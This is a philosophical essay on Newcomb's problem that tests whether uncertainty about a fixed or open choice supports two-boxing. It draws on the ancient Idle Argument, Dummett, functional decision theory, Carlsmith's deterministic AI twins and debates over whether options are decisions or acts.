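The one-boxer uses the top line. The predictor's skill determines P(g | y), the probability of each prediction given each choice, and the agent is free to set P(y). Against a perfect predictor, the agent does best by making one-boxing certain, which pays $1,000,000. The two-boxer uses the bottom line, where the predictor sets P(g) and the agent is free to set P(y | g), except that it must be the same for both predictions because the agent doesn't know which one the predictor made. Two-boxing is then best whatever P(g) is.

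Wolpert and Benford prove that the two kinds of freedom are almost never compatible. Let the predictor's accuracy be *a*, and let the agent one-box with probability z. For the choice to be independent of the prediction, the odds of one-boxing must be the same after either prediction:

*a*z / [(1 − *a*)(1 − z)] = (1 − *a*)z / [*a*(1 − z)]

In the two-boxer's game, the chance of one-boxing must be the same whichever act the predictor expected. If z is the overall chance of one-boxing and *a* is the predictor's accuracy, this requires *a*² = (1 − *a*)² unless z is 0 or 1, so *a* must be one half. By contrast, if the predictor is 90% accurate and the agent is equally likely to do either act, the chance of one-boxing is 90% when the predictor expected it and 10% when it did not. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question has no answer until someone says which game the agent is playing.

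Neal objects that a game in which choice and prediction are independent leaves out the predictor's skill, which is the whole point of the story. The two-boxer doesn't need that independence either, since causal decision theory requires only that the choice has no influence on the prediction. A causal theorist can therefore accept every probability in the one-boxer's game and still take both boxes. This reply seems right, but the proof does count against anyone who uses "open" to mean "independent of the prediction", because a predictor has no skill at predicting choices that are open in that sense.

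The computer scientist Fourny (2019), in *Contingent free choice*, puts the difference in terms of what would have happened if the agent had chosen otherwise. His subject is quantum physics, where proofs that no theory can improve on quantum predictions assume that experimenters choose their measurements freely. He distinguishes two meanings of this:

- *Independent* free choice: everything that the decision could not have caused would have been the same if the agent had decided differently, and is also uncorrelated with the decision.
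- *Contingent* free choice: for each option, there is a possible world in which the agent takes it. The past, including the prediction, may be different in that world.

Fourny links independent free choice with taking two boxes and contingent free choice with taking one. On the contingent view, an agent who takes one box could have taken two, but the predictor would then have foreseen that choice and left the opaque box empty. He stresses that this is a claim about which possible worlds are closest to the actual one, and that it doesn't require the choice to influence the past.

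But contingent free choice doesn't by itself favour one box. The definition leaves open whether the prediction would have been different if the person had chosen differently, and Fourny gets the one-box answer by adding the assumption that the prediction is correct in every possible world. He gives his predictor a record of 1,000 correct predictions in 1,000 games, but that can't establish this assumption, because it covers only what people did and not what the predictor would have expected if they had done something else. Many two-boxers also fit neither of Fourny's pairings of a kind of freedom with a number of boxes. They accept that the choice is correlated with the prediction but deny that a different choice would have meant a different prediction. His remark that free choice is "not a yes-no matter" is therefore a better guide than the pairings.

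### Is the story incoherent?

The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave a more radical response in 1977, arguing that no conceivable situation fits everything the story is naturally taken to specify. Neal reports that Mackie also thought asking what to do is "idle" if the agent's earlier character determines the choice, though he softened this for cases where character doesn't rigidly determine it. That exception is important because it covers every predictor that works from tendencies. Neal's category scenario answers Mackie only for moderately accurate predictors. Mackie's target was a highly accurate one, and the scenario doesn't show that an almost infallible predictor is possible without simulating people.

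Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, argues that the story contradicts itself. If the agent chooses the opposite of whatever the predictor expects, and the predictor expects whatever the agent chooses, then the agent chooses the opposite of what it chooses, much as the Liar sentence ("this sentence is false") is true if it is false. On this view, the predictor only reflects the agent's own choice, which hides the fact that the agent is trying to outwit itself, and neither answer to the puzzle is right.

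Slezak also denies that a common cause, such as an earlier state of the agent's brain, explains the predictor's success. If that state came before the decision, the agent could still go against it, and a reliable predictor would have foreseen that. If the state is the decision itself, it came too late to influence the prediction.

The contradiction is real for an agent determined to defy a perfect predictor. If both boxes were transparent and the agent took two whenever it saw the million and one whenever it didn't, no prediction about it could be correct. But when one box is opaque, the agent doesn't know which prediction to defy, and there is no contradiction if it simply chooses as the predictor expected, whether it takes one box or two. Slezak's own predictor is also right only 95% of the time. He wants to close the gap between the agent's earlier state and its decision, but a state that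 makes a decision 95% likely leaves that gap open, because the agent decides otherwise one time in twenty.

Slezak proposes to stage the problem with electrodes that detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding. Neal calls this ridiculous because it leaves less than half a second between prediction and choice. The puzzle requires the agent to be able to think the matter through after the predictor has filled the boxes.

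The blogger thiagovscoelho (2026), in *Newcomb's problem is incoherent*, makes a related argument from what the agent knows. If the agent knows that the predictor is accurate, which choice it thinks best, and that it will make that choice, then it can work out the prediction, which it isn't supposed to know in the story. This is a problem only if the agent knows all three things. With a predictor that is 90% accurate, an agent that has made up its mind should be 90% confident about the prediction, which is consistent with the story. Even an agent that was certain it would two-box, and so certain that the box was empty, would get $1,000 more by taking both.

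### What is left of the premise

The first premise of the uncertainty argument says that the choice is either fixed or open. This is true if "open" just means "not fixed", but the open choices then include every case in which character, habit or good reasons make an act likely without settling it. The predictor's record also becomes a much poorer guide to how many choices are open. If a proportion q of past choices were open, and the predictor was right about those with probability b, its overall accuracy was 1 − q × (1 − b). For a predictor that is right 99% of the time, this gives:

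| Accuracy on open choices (b) | Proportion of choices that are open (q) | Expected gain from trying to two-box | Evidential advantage of one-boxing if the choice is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | $20 | −$1,000 |
| 90% | 10% | $100 | $799,000 |
| 95% | 20% | $200 | $899,000 |
| 99% | 100% | $1,000 | $979,000 |

The earlier estimate that only 2% of choices are open assumed that the predictor does no better than a coin toss at predicting open choices. Without that assumption, the predictor's record is compatible with every choice being open. This helps the causal decision theorist's case, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more in every open case and there may be many more of them. But an evidential decision theorist would now take one box in nearly all of those cases, so the possibility that a choice is open gives one-boxers little reason to change their minds.

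Successful prediction is weak evidence that the agent's choice is already fixed, so the agent also needs some other reason to think it might be. Determinism is the most obvious one, but it would fix the choices of predictable and unpredictable people alike, usually through their own reasoning.

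## If the choice is fixed, does deliberating make no difference?

The uncertainty argument requires that if an agent's choice is already fixed, the agent gets the same amount whatever it tries to do. Although this seems almost trivial, since effort seemingly can't change a fixed choice, philosophers have distrusted this kind of reasoning since antiquity because it would also show that a sick person has no reason to call a doctor.

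### The Idle Argument

Greek philosophers called this reasoning the *argos logos*, or Idle Argument. Cicero sets it out in *De Fato* ("On Fate"), written in 44 BC, using the example of an illness. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Cicero remarks that people who obeyed this argument would do nothing in life. He adds that the argument can be made just as well without fate, by starting from the claim that "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity.

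*Is Diogenianus a Source for Chrysippus' Reply to the Idle Argument?* (Ferreira 2012) points out that the words "whether or not" can make two different claims. For the patient who will recover, they mean that he would recover even without a doctor, so calling one isn't necessary. For the patient who won't recover, they mean that he would stay ill even with a doctor, so calling one isn't sufficient. Neither claim follows from the outcome being fated. A patient who is fated to recover may do so because he calls a doctor.

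Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC, gave this answer although he believed that everything happens by fate. According to Cicero, he distinguished simple facts from complex ones, in which one event is fated together with another. If Laius is fated to have a son, it is wrong to add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman", since both events are fated. If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, it is wrong to add "whether or not he has an opponent". In the same way, calling the doctor is as much fated as recovering.

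In another of Chrysippus's examples, someone predicts that the boxer Hegesarchus will leave his match without taking a blow. It would be absurd to expect Hegesarchus to fight with his arms down because of this, since the prediction was based on how well he guards himself. Ferreira thinks that Chrysippus used the example against a related objection about praise and blame, but it answers the Idle Argument equally well, because the boxer still needs to keep his guard up even if the prediction is certain to come true.

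### An air raid and a prayer

*On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) identifies the Idle Argument with the "standard" argument for fatalism that philosophers still discuss. The best-known modern version comes from Dummett, who recalls in *Bringing About the Past* (1964) that the argument was very popular in London during the bombing. In his version, the siren sounds and a man sets off for the shelter. A fatalist tells him that he is either going to be killed by a bomb or not. If he is, his precautions will be ineffective, and if he isn't, they are superfluous, so he may as well stay where he is.

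Dummett takes it for granted that nobody wants to accept this. He doesn't fault the opening statement, which is a tautology, and he says the next two steps are either both valid or both invalid. The step to "superfluous" is probably the easier one to fault. Suppose a bomb would kill 10 of every 1,000 people who stay in the street, but only 1 of every 1,000 who shelter. Then 999 of every 1,000 who shelter will survive, and it was true all along that they would. But about 9 of those survivors would have died in the street, so their precautions weren't superfluous.

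Dummett compares the fatalist's argument with one about the past. A father hears that a ship sank two hours ago, leaving few survivors, and prays that his son was among them. Someone objects that the son has either drowned or not. If he has, the prayer can't be answered, and if he hasn't, it is superfluous. This objection has the same form as the argument about the bombs, and Dummett asks how anyone could refute the fatalist without also refuting the objection.

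The father in Dummett's example can explain why his prayer makes sense by saying that God knew at the time of the disaster that he was going to pray, and may have saved the son for that reason. Dummett notes that if human beings could have such foreknowledge, a person could act *in order that* someone should have known about the act beforehand and been influenced by it. He wrote this five years before Nozick published Newcomb's problem, but it fairly describes what a one-boxer hopes to do.

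The question also challenges two-boxers, because they ordinarily argue that the million is either there or not, and that leaving the $1,000 is pointless in both cases. A causal decision theorist can answer that going to a shelter affects whether a bomb kills you, whereas taking one box doesn't affect what is in it. This answer is a reasonable way to keep the ordinary dominance argument while rejecting the fatalist's argument against taking shelter. But it can't support the claim that trying makes no difference when the choice is fixed, because what an agent tries to do normally affects which boxes it picks up.

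### The same step with two boxes

The claim about fixed choices can be broken into steps and set beside Cicero's version:

| Idle Argument | Uncertainty argument, fixed case |
|---|---|
| If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. | If the agent is fixed to one-box, it will one-box whatever it tries to do. |
| If you are fated not to recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor. | If the agent is fixed to two-box, it will two-box whatever it tries to do. |
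| You are fated either to recover or not to recover. | A fixed choice is fixed either to one-boxing or to two-boxing. |
| So calling a doctor makes no difference. | So, if the choice is fixed, trying makes no difference. |

In both columns, the argument moves from what will happen to what would happen even if the agent acted or reasoned differently. An agent may be fixed to two-box because it will accept an argument for two-boxing. It doesn't follow that it would still have taken both boxes if the argument hadn't convinced it.

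The uncertainty argument is more limited than the ancient one, since it treats only the fixed case in this way and bases the decision on the open case. A patient could similarly reason that he should call a doctor because a doctor can't hurt if his fate is settled and may help if it isn't. This is good advice, but the patient has badly underestimated what the doctor is worth. Suppose that recovery is worth $100,000 to him and a doctor would raise his chance of recovering by 10 percentage points, which makes the visit worth $10,000. If he is 99% sure that everything is fated and counts the doctor as useless in that case, he will value the visit at only $100 and won't go if the fee is $200.

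The patient wrongly ignores the cases in which he is fated to recover because the doctor treats him. For the same reason, it isn't safe to treat every case in which the choice is fixed in Newcomb's problem as a tie and leave it out of the calculation.

### Fixed through deliberation, or regardless of it

A choice is fixed through deliberation if something settled it in advance by way of the agent's own reasoning, so that different reasoning would go with a different act. For example, a chess program's code and the position on the board determine its next move, but they do so by making the program examine and compare possible moves. The fact that the move is predetermined is no reason to delete that part of the program.

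A choice is fixed regardless of deliberation if the same act would follow whatever the agent concluded. If someone has welded the two boxes together, an agent that decides to take only the opaque box will pick up both. If someone has instead bolted the transparent box to the table, an agent that decides to take both will leave with only the opaque one. In each case the agent gets the same amount whatever it tries, and we can explain why without supposing a strange last-minute change of mind.

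Chrysippus used a rolling cylinder to illustrate how an event can have earlier causes and still depend on the thing it happens to. Someone who pushes the cylinder starts it moving, but it rolls because of its shape. He thought that an impression from outside similarly prompts the mind to agree or disagree, while the mind's own nature determines which it does.

What he meant by a simple fact is less clear. Cicero's example is that Socrates will die on a certain day, whatever he does. In Ferreira's account of the debate, David Sedley suggests that if Socrates had escaped from prison, he would have died on the same day in some other way, perhaps after falling ill in flight. Susanne Bobzien objects that this reading would encourage the lazy patient again, since he could say that his death from the disease may also be a simple fact. Ferreira proposes that "simple" and "complex" apply to descriptions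 of events, so that a vague description fits many different histories while a more precise one does not.

Sedley's reading shows that a choice is fixed regardless of deliberation only if something would lead different lines of reasoning to the same act, as the weld does. Determinism alone implies that the actual past leads to one act, but not that a different line of thought would have led there too. A predictor's success doesn't show this either, because a predictor who knows how an agent reasons could do just as well as one who knows about the weld.

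Bobzien's worry still has some force, because an agent might not know which kind of case it is in and can reasonably give some credence to a hidden weld. But in the usual stories the predictor studies brains or characters, which gives the agent no particular reason to suspect a weld. If such an agent's choice is fixed at all, it is much more likely to be fixed through the agent's own deliberation.

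### Suppose the agent had concluded otherwise

Imagine an agent that considers the uncertainty argument, accepts it and takes both boxes. The predictor foresaw this, so the agent gets $1,000. What would the agent have got if it had concluded that it should take one box? There are three ways to fill in the story:

- *The act stays the same.* The agent would have tried to take one box but ended up with both, and would still have got $1,000.
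- *The act changes and the boxes stay the same.* The agent would have taken only the opaque box, which was empty, and got nothing.
- *The act and the prediction both change.* The agent would have taken only the opaque box, the predictor would have foreseen this, and the agent would have got $1,000,000.

The same exercise works for an agent that in fact takes one box and gets the million:

| If the agent had concluded otherwise | Two-boxer, who in fact gets $1,000 | One-boxer, who in fact gets $1,000,000 |
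|---|---|---|
| Same act | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Different act, same boxes | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Different act, different prediction | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Trying makes no difference only if the act would have been the same had you tried to do otherwise, as it would with welded boxes. If the act would have changed but the contents of the boxes would not, trying to two-box gains $1,000, whether the choice is fixed or open. This is the ordinary dominance argument, and it does not depend on uncertainty about whether the choice is open. If the prediction would have changed too, trying to two-box costs $999,000, and the fixed case favours one-boxing.

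These amounts can be added to the earlier calculation. As before, q is the agent's credence that its choice is open. Let f be its credence that the choice is fixed through deliberation, and let D be the amount that trying to two-box gains in that case. Choices fixed regardless of deliberation contribute nothing, so:

Expected gain from trying to two-box = q × $1,000 + f × D

D is $1,000 if the boxes would have stayed the same, and −$999,000 if the prediction would have changed. For an agent that is 1% confident that its choice is open, the results are:

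| Credence that the choice is fixed through deliberation (f) | Expected gain if the boxes would have stayed the same | Expected gain if the prediction would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | $10 |
| 0.00001 | $10.01 | $0.01 |
| 0.01 | $20 | −$9,980 |
| 0.5 | $510 | −$499,490 |
| 0.99 | $1,000 | −$989,000 |

The top row is the original calculation, in which the agent is certain that no fixed choice comes about through its own reasoning. In the right-hand column, the advice reverses once f is greater than q/999, which here is about one in 100,000. An agent could hardly be confident enough to rule out a probability that small. The argument's conclusion therefore depends on which supposition is correct, and an agent that already thinks the boxes would have stayed the same doesn't need the argument in order to take both.

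### When is the advice any use?

An agent can benefit from the advice to try to take both boxes only if accepting it makes a difference to what the agent does. That leads to an objection:

1. Accepting the argument helps the agent only if the agent's deliberation affects its act.
2. The argument assumes that if the choice is fixed, deliberation doesn't affect the act.
3. If this assumption is true, accepting the argument is useless whenever the choice is fixed.
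4. If deliberation does affect the act in some fixed cases, the assumption is false. In those cases, a predictor that can read the agent's deliberation will have foreseen that the agent would accept the argument, and will have left the opaque box empty.

A defender can answer that advice only has to suit the people who can follow it. Telling people carried out by a current to swim parallel to the shore is good advice, even though it's useless to those who can't swim. In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know whether its deliberation has any effect. If it has none, the advice does no harm, and if it has some, the agent should want to have reached the right conclusion.

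This reply shows that the argument doesn't contradict itself. An argument by cases may assume in one case what it denies in another, so this one can assume that deliberation works when the choice is open and doesn't when it is fixed. The reply would be enough if the objection were only that the argument relies on deliberation while allowing that it may have no effect.

But agents without open choices can follow the advice too. An agent whose choice is fixed through deliberation can read the argument, find it convincing and therefore take both boxes. The choice was settled in advance, but the argument still helped cause it, much as the doctor helps cause the recovery in Chrysippus's answer. So the reply brings back the cases that the argument had set aside as ties. The value of the advice to these agents again depends on whether the contents of the boxes would have been the same if they had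 chosen differently.

Suppose 100 agents consider the argument, one of them has an open choice, and the predictor has read the deliberation of the other 99. If all 99 accept the argument, they leave with $99,000 in total. If all 99 reject it and take one box, they leave with $99 million. A causal decision theorist will say that this compares two groups whom the predictor treated differently, and that each agent in the first group got as much as they could, given that one box was empty. The theorist may be right, but is then defending ordinary two-boxing and has given up the claim that those 99 agents would have got the same amount whatever they concluded.

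The defender could still insist that an agent can't *really* follow advice if something has already settled whether it will. That raises the question of what an agent must believe to deliberate. But the calculation depends on how much money the agent would have got if it had reached a different conclusion, not on whether accepting the advice counts as real choosing.

### Calculators and real choices

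The commenter who prompted Panickssery's reply on LessWrong defended a different view of the agent. Different calculators all show 83 when someone enters 71 + 12, although they don't communicate, because the sum itself settles the answer. On this view, an agent is also an algorithm, which may run in a human body or a data centre, and a predictor may work out its result in advance. The algorithm's output settles both what the agent does and what the predictor expects, so even if the choice is fixed, the agent's reasoning fixes it.

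The commenter also argued that a prediction doesn't constrain an agent's reasoning. If someone told an agent that it was going to pick 5, the agent could pick 6 to spite them. The predictor can therefore be reliable only if it hides its prediction from such contrary agents, and the agent still has to do all the reasoning itself. A person uploaded to a computer would still have to think through a hard choice, even if another computer had already run the same program.

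Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and on LessWrong have developed this idea into a family of theories called logical decision theory. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* gives the basic rule that an agent should decide as though it were choosing the output of its own decision algorithm. If the agent imagines its algorithm producing "one-box", it must also imagine that the predictor expected this, so the agent prefers to take one box. Under causal decision theory, the agent instead imagines that everything before the act stays the same and only the act and its later effects change, so an empty box would stay empty.

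Panickssery rejected this picture because it leaves out what she counts as real choice, in which another option stays available until the agent decides. In her view, the agent in this picture discovers what its algorithm was going to do rather than making a choice, so asking what it should do makes no more sense than asking whether a calculator should print 83 or 84.

Her reply combines two claims that ancient writers kept apart. Cicero reports that Carneades, a later opponent of the Stoics, argued against fate on the ground that nothing would be in our power if earlier causes produced everything. The Idle Argument claims instead that the same result would follow whatever a person did. Someone could agree with Carneades that a deterministic agent has no real power over its choice and still hold that its deliberation makes a difference. Similarly, a thermostat has no free will, but its setting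 still affects the temperature of the room.

The uncertainty argument depends on the claim about difference, but Panickssery's conception of real choice supports only the claim about power. If she is right about real choice, an agent whose choice is fixed has no decision to make, as she said in her original post. The agent's two possible conclusions could still lead to different amounts of money, though, and the dominance argument requires the amounts to be equal.

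The forum post *Decisions are not about changing the world* agrees with her that nobody has the magical power to change the world by deciding, yet it recommends one-boxing. It compares a person to a passenger who turns a fake steering wheel while learning where the car is going. With a perfect predictor there are only two possible worlds, one with a rich one-boxer and one with a poor two-boxer, and the agent finds out which is real by deciding. A commenter objected that drivers really do steer cars, which seems a fair complaint about the metaphor, since the agent's reasoning helps determine where the car goes. But the post shows that denying free will altogether doesn't by itself produce a tie between one-boxing and two-boxing.

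### Deterministic twins

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example in which it is especially hard to believe that deliberation makes no difference. On Monday, someone copies a deterministic AI system and places the two copies far apart, in identical surroundings. On Friday, each must either send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself. Each cares only about its own money. Their shared program and what they will see already determine on Monday which option both copies will choose on Friday.

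The payoffs match Newcomb's problem. Each copy gets $1,000,000 if both send the money and $1,000 if both take the smaller sum. Causal decision theory recommends taking the $1,000, because neither copy can causally affect the other. Carlsmith thinks this is crazy. Whatever one copy writes on its whiteboard will also appear on the other's, even if they try to make the boards differ. He concludes that a copy has a kind of control over what its twin does, even though no signal passes between them.

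Carlsmith distinguishes control from change. If a copy decides on Friday to send the money, then it was already true on Monday that the program would send it, and the decision doesn't alter that. He compares this with ordinary decisions in a deterministic world, which don't change the future from one thing to another either. If an agent can control a future that the past has already settled, Carlsmith sees less reason to deny that it can control some facts about the past.

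Carlsmith also objects to the numbers a causal decision theorist uses. A copy that is 99% confident its twin will take the $1,000 values sending the money at only $10,000. But it should never expect to get $10,000 if it sends the money, since its twin will do the same and it will get $1,000,000. A causal theorist can answer that the $10,000 is meant to measure what sending the money would bring about, not to forecast the result. This is then the familiar dispute between causal and evidential decision theory, though Carlsmith's example makes the causal answer harder to accept.

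Suppose both copies consider the uncertainty argument and their program leads them to accept it. Each takes the $1,000 and gets nothing more. It would be strange to tell them that their reasoning made no difference because the program had already settled their choice. If the program had led them to reject the argument, they would have pressed the other button, and each would have received $1,000,000.

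### Ensuring without causing

In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), John Leslie calls this kind of control quasi-causing. He imagines crossing a plain in a universe whose two halves are perfectly symmetrical, and meeting what looks like a giant mirror but is really his double. If he were to throw a stone at a bird, his double would throw one too. Leslie therefore *ensures* that the second stone will fly, though he doesn't cause it to. He says that quasi-causing is as good as causing for getting things done.

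Leslie's version of Newcomb's problem has a predictor called Professor Laplace, who has been right 20,000 times in a row. Laplace uses a computer replica of Leslie that develops faster than Leslie. If Leslie takes the $1,000, he ensures that his replica has already taken a replica of the money. Laplace will have seen this and left the opaque box empty. So Leslie's act quasi-causes an earlier event in the computer, and that event causes, in the ordinary way, the box to be empty.

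Leslie thinks the dominance argument goes wrong by treating the agent's choice and the computer's as disconnected. He asks the reader to replace the computer with an actor who watches the agent and tries to copy everything the agent does. A table of payoffs would still show that one option is better whatever the actor does, but nobody would rely on it, since the actor will probably do the same as the agent. Leslie sees no reason to rely on the table with the computer either, if it copies the agent equally well. He would still take one box if the computer were right only 92% of the time, and he rejects Nozick's claim that everyone would take both at 60%.

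A causal theorist can accept everything about the actor and still resist the conclusion about the computer, since the agent causes what the actor does. Leslie also admits that his double ensures that he throws a stone just as much as he ensures that the double does. His notion of ensuring depends on the claim that the double would have acted differently if he had. In Newcomb's problem, this is the supposition that the prediction would have changed along with the act. Two-boxers reject that supposition, so the notion of ensuring can't be used to prove it.

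Leslie sensibly limits the idea. If similar genes make identical twins behave alike, one twin's behaviour can quasi-cause the other's, but neither twin quasi-causes the genes. So a person can't ensure that they lack a disease by avoiding a habit associated with it. Leslie can therefore agree with Nozick about the man who gives up scholarship for baseball, and still take one box.

How far his argument extends to Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works. If Laplace runs a replica that considers the same arguments, a different conclusion would plausibly have gone with a different prediction. Neal's predictor uses facts such as a person's height and whether they have taken a philosophy course. If that person had reached a different conclusion on the day, their height and the predictor's records would have been the same. Leslie counts even crude resemblance between people as a basis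 for quasi-causing, so he might still take one box. But here it is more natural to say that the contents of the boxes would have been the same if the person had chosen differently.

### What functional decision theory asks the agent to suppose

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have developed the algorithmic picture into functional decision theory (FDT). The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explains how it differs from causal decision theory. A causal agent asks what would happen if it took one box or two, while an FDT agent asks what would happen if FDT *recommended* one box or two. If FDT recommended two-boxing, the predictor would probably have foreseen that any FDT agent would two-box, so the opaque box would probably be empty.

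In a referee report for a philosophy journal, parts of which he published, Schwarz objects among other things that FDT asks the agent to suppose something mathematically impossible. If FDT is a function that gives the output "one-box" for Newcomb's problem, it can't give "two-box", just as 71 + 12 can't equal 84. Mathematicians do suppose impossible things, such as that there is a largest prime number, but they do so to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. By that reasoning, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

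The same difficulty arises for Carlsmith's twins if someone already knows what their program will do. If it takes the $1,000, then supposing that it sends the money contradicts the description of the case. One can then prove both that its twin would also have sent the money and that the twin would not have. Yudkowsky and Soares recognise that they haven't said how to reason from such suppositions, and treat this as the main open problem for their theory.

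Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes one box in this problem. This is not a mathematical impossibility, because some possible agents are of that kind. The objection to the uncertainty argument can use this more modest supposition, since it needs only that an agent could have reasoned differently, not a theory of what would follow if arithmetic were different.

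Schwarz also thinks FDT's advice can be insane. Suppose a blackmailer who is very good at predicting how people respond threatens to reveal a secret that would ruin you unless you pay $1. You know you will never be in such a situation again. According to FDT, you shouldn't pay, because if you were the kind of person who refuses, you probably wouldn't have been blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer choose not to be. He grants that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises. The case differs from an ordinary Newcomb's problem because the victim can already see what the blackmailer has done.

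In discussing Newcomb's problem, he asks what would happen if you took only the opaque box, given that it is in fact empty. The natural answer in ordinary English is that you would get an empty box. He allows that if the predictor is very reliable, people can also hear the question in a "backtracking" sense, which lets the past differ to fit the different act, so that you would get a million. But he thinks the ordinary sense is still available, and that it is the more obvious one when the predictor is less reliable.

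A two-boxer who received $1,000 would have received a different amount if it had concluded that it should take only the opaque box. It would have got nothing if Schwarz is right that the box would still have been empty, or $1 million if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the box would have been full.

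## Is what an agent tries to do evidence of what it is fixed to do?

An evidential decision theorist can reject the uncertainty argument by asking what the agent learns from its own attempt, without settling what would have happened if the agent had reasoned differently. If agents that try to take one box are usually fixed to take one box, then trying to one-box is evidence that the opaque box is full, and the two attempts are not equally good even when the choice is fixed. How much this matters depends on how closely fixed acts match attempts, and on whether an agent can choose what it attempts.

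### Why rank attempts instead of acts?

Most decision theory ranks acts, such as taking one box, whereas the uncertainty argument ranks attempts. Some philosophers have separate reasons for ranking attempts or decisions instead of acts. In 2002 John Pollock criticised decision theorists for assuming that an agent can infallibly perform any act it chooses, an assumption he called action omnipotence.

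Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, gives an example of what goes wrong. Jane is hiking and comes to a fast-flowing creek that she is able to ford, though she seriously doubts that she can. The expected utility of fording the creek leaves out the danger of failing, because fording it means getting across. Suppose that getting across is worth 100 to Jane, going home is worth 60, and being swept away is worth −1,000. If she thinks she has an 80% chance of success, fording the creek is worth 100, but *deciding* to ford it is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. She should go home, but we get that answer only if we compare going home with deciding to ford the creek, rather than with fording it.

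Hedden concludes that an agent's options are the decisions it can make at the time. He wants an option to be something the agent can do and believes it can do, and he wants agents with the same beliefs and desires to have the same options. Acts don't meet these conditions, since Jane's double might have the same thoughts but face a creek she can't cross. Decisions seem to do better, because what a person can decide seems to depend only on what is in her mind.

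### Can the attempt be fixed too?

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) agrees that ordinary acts make poor options, but he doubts that decisions are much better. Someone can be unsure what she has decided, whether she has the willpower to make a given decision, or whether she is a genuine decision-maker. A demon might be monitoring her brain, ready to strike her down if she is about to decide to turn left.

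Koon (2020) turns this kind of case into a general argument against Hedden in *Options Must Be External*. Any agent could have a mental duplicate who is about to be crushed by a bus, has no time to decide anything, and therefore has no options. If agents in the same mental state must have the same options, then no agent has any. Koon avoids this result by allowing an agent's options to depend partly on the world outside its mind. An agent can then be wrong about what it is able to decide, just as Jane can be wrong about the creek.

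An agent that doubts whether its act is open can have the same doubt about its attempt, which is awkward for the uncertainty argument. The argument must then be repeated for the attempt. If the attempt is already fixed, it makes no difference what the agent tries to try, and if it is open, trying to take both boxes is at least as good as trying to take only one. So the agent should try to try to take both boxes, as a smoker might resolve to make a serious attempt at quitting. But that resolution may also be fixed, so the argument has to be repeated again, without end.

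The seriousness of the regress depends on what might have fixed the choice. If someone has welded the boxes together, only the act is fixed, so the agent can still try to take one box and the regress never starts. If something has an independent 50% chance of having interfered at each step, the expected gain is $500 for trying to two-box, $250 for trying to try, and less than $1 by the tenth step. The advice is the same at every step, but the agent never reaches anything it can be sure of choosing.

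Determinism would fix every step, so an agent would be no freer to form an intention than to pick up a box. An agent that gives determinism a probability of one half, and is sure that its choice is open otherwise, could calculate an expected gain of $500 at any step. Moving from acts to attempts solves Jane's problem, which is that something may prevent her from doing what she decides to do, but it doesn't help an agent whose decision may itself be fixed.

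Hedden and Schwarz respond to the demon by limiting what decision theory covers. Hedden says that if a demon blocks the decision that looks best to an agent, there is nothing the agent ought to do. Schwarz is inclined to apply decision theory only to agents with full control over their decisions. Koon thinks Hedden excuses too much. Suppose an imp prevents someone from deciding to invest his savings. He can still choose between buying lottery tickets and jumping into a woodchipper, and it would be irrational to jump. Koon's objection seems right, but it applies only when an agent has at least two options left, and an agent whose attempt is fixed has only one.

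Schwarz also notices a puzzle about someone who only *suspects* that the demon is there. If she manages to decide to turn left, there was no demon. An expected utility calculated on the supposition that she decides to turn left therefore ignores the demon, even though the demon seems a good reason to avoid that decision. We can make a similar inference in Newcomb's problem. If we suppose that an agent tries to take one box, we can infer that nothing had fixed it to try to take both. Evidential decision theory gives this inference a great deal of weight.

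### What the evidence is worth

None of these writers calculated how much evidence from an attempt would be worth in Newcomb's problem. The calculation below is not theirs. Besides the usual payoffs and q, the agent's credence that its choice is open, it needs only two probabilities:

- m is the probability that an agent whose act is fixed does what it tries to do.
- *a* is the predictor's accuracy about fixed acts.

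Assume that what the agent tries to do gives it no evidence about whether its choice is open or, if it is open, about what the predictor expected.

By the evidential formula, being fixed to one-box is better than being fixed to two-box by (2*a* − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is $979,000 for a predictor that is 99% accurate. If the act is fixed, an agent that tries to one-box has probability m of being fixed to one-box, while an agent that tries to two-box has probability 1 − m. The difference is 2m − 1. If the choice is open, trying to one-box loses $1,000. Putting these together:

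Evidential gain from trying to one-box = (1 − q)(2m − 1)[(2*a* − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000] − q × $1,000

If the agent is 50% confident that its choice is open, the predictor is 99% accurate and fixed acts always match attempts, this comes to 0.5 × $979,000 − $500 = $489,000. With the same q and *a*, other values of m give:

| Probability that a fixed act matches the attempt (m) | Evidential gain from trying to one-box |
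|---|---|
| 0.5 | −$500 |
| 0.5005 | about $0 |
| 0.51 | $9,290 |
| 0.6 | $97,400 |
| 0.9 | $391,100 |
| 1 | $489,000 |

When m is one half, an attempt is no evidence of what the agent is fixed to do. Evidential decision theory then agrees with the uncertainty argument, and trying to two-box is better by q × $1,000. But evidential decision theory recommends trying to one-box if just 5,006 out of every 10,000 agents with fixed choices do what they try to do and the other 4,994 do the opposite.

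Greater confidence that the choice is open does little to strengthen the case for trying to two-box. If an agent is 99% confident that its choice is open (q = 0.99), trying to one-box is still better if m, the probability that a fixed act matches the attempt, is above about 0.55. If fixed acts always match attempts, trying to two-box is better only for an agent more than 99.89% confident that its choice is open.

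### How often do fixed acts match attempts?

If determinism is what might have fixed the choice, m is probably close to 1. People who try to pick up one light box nearly always do. Nobody keeps separate records for fixed and open acts, but if determinism is true, every past act was fixed, so all this experience is of fixed acts.

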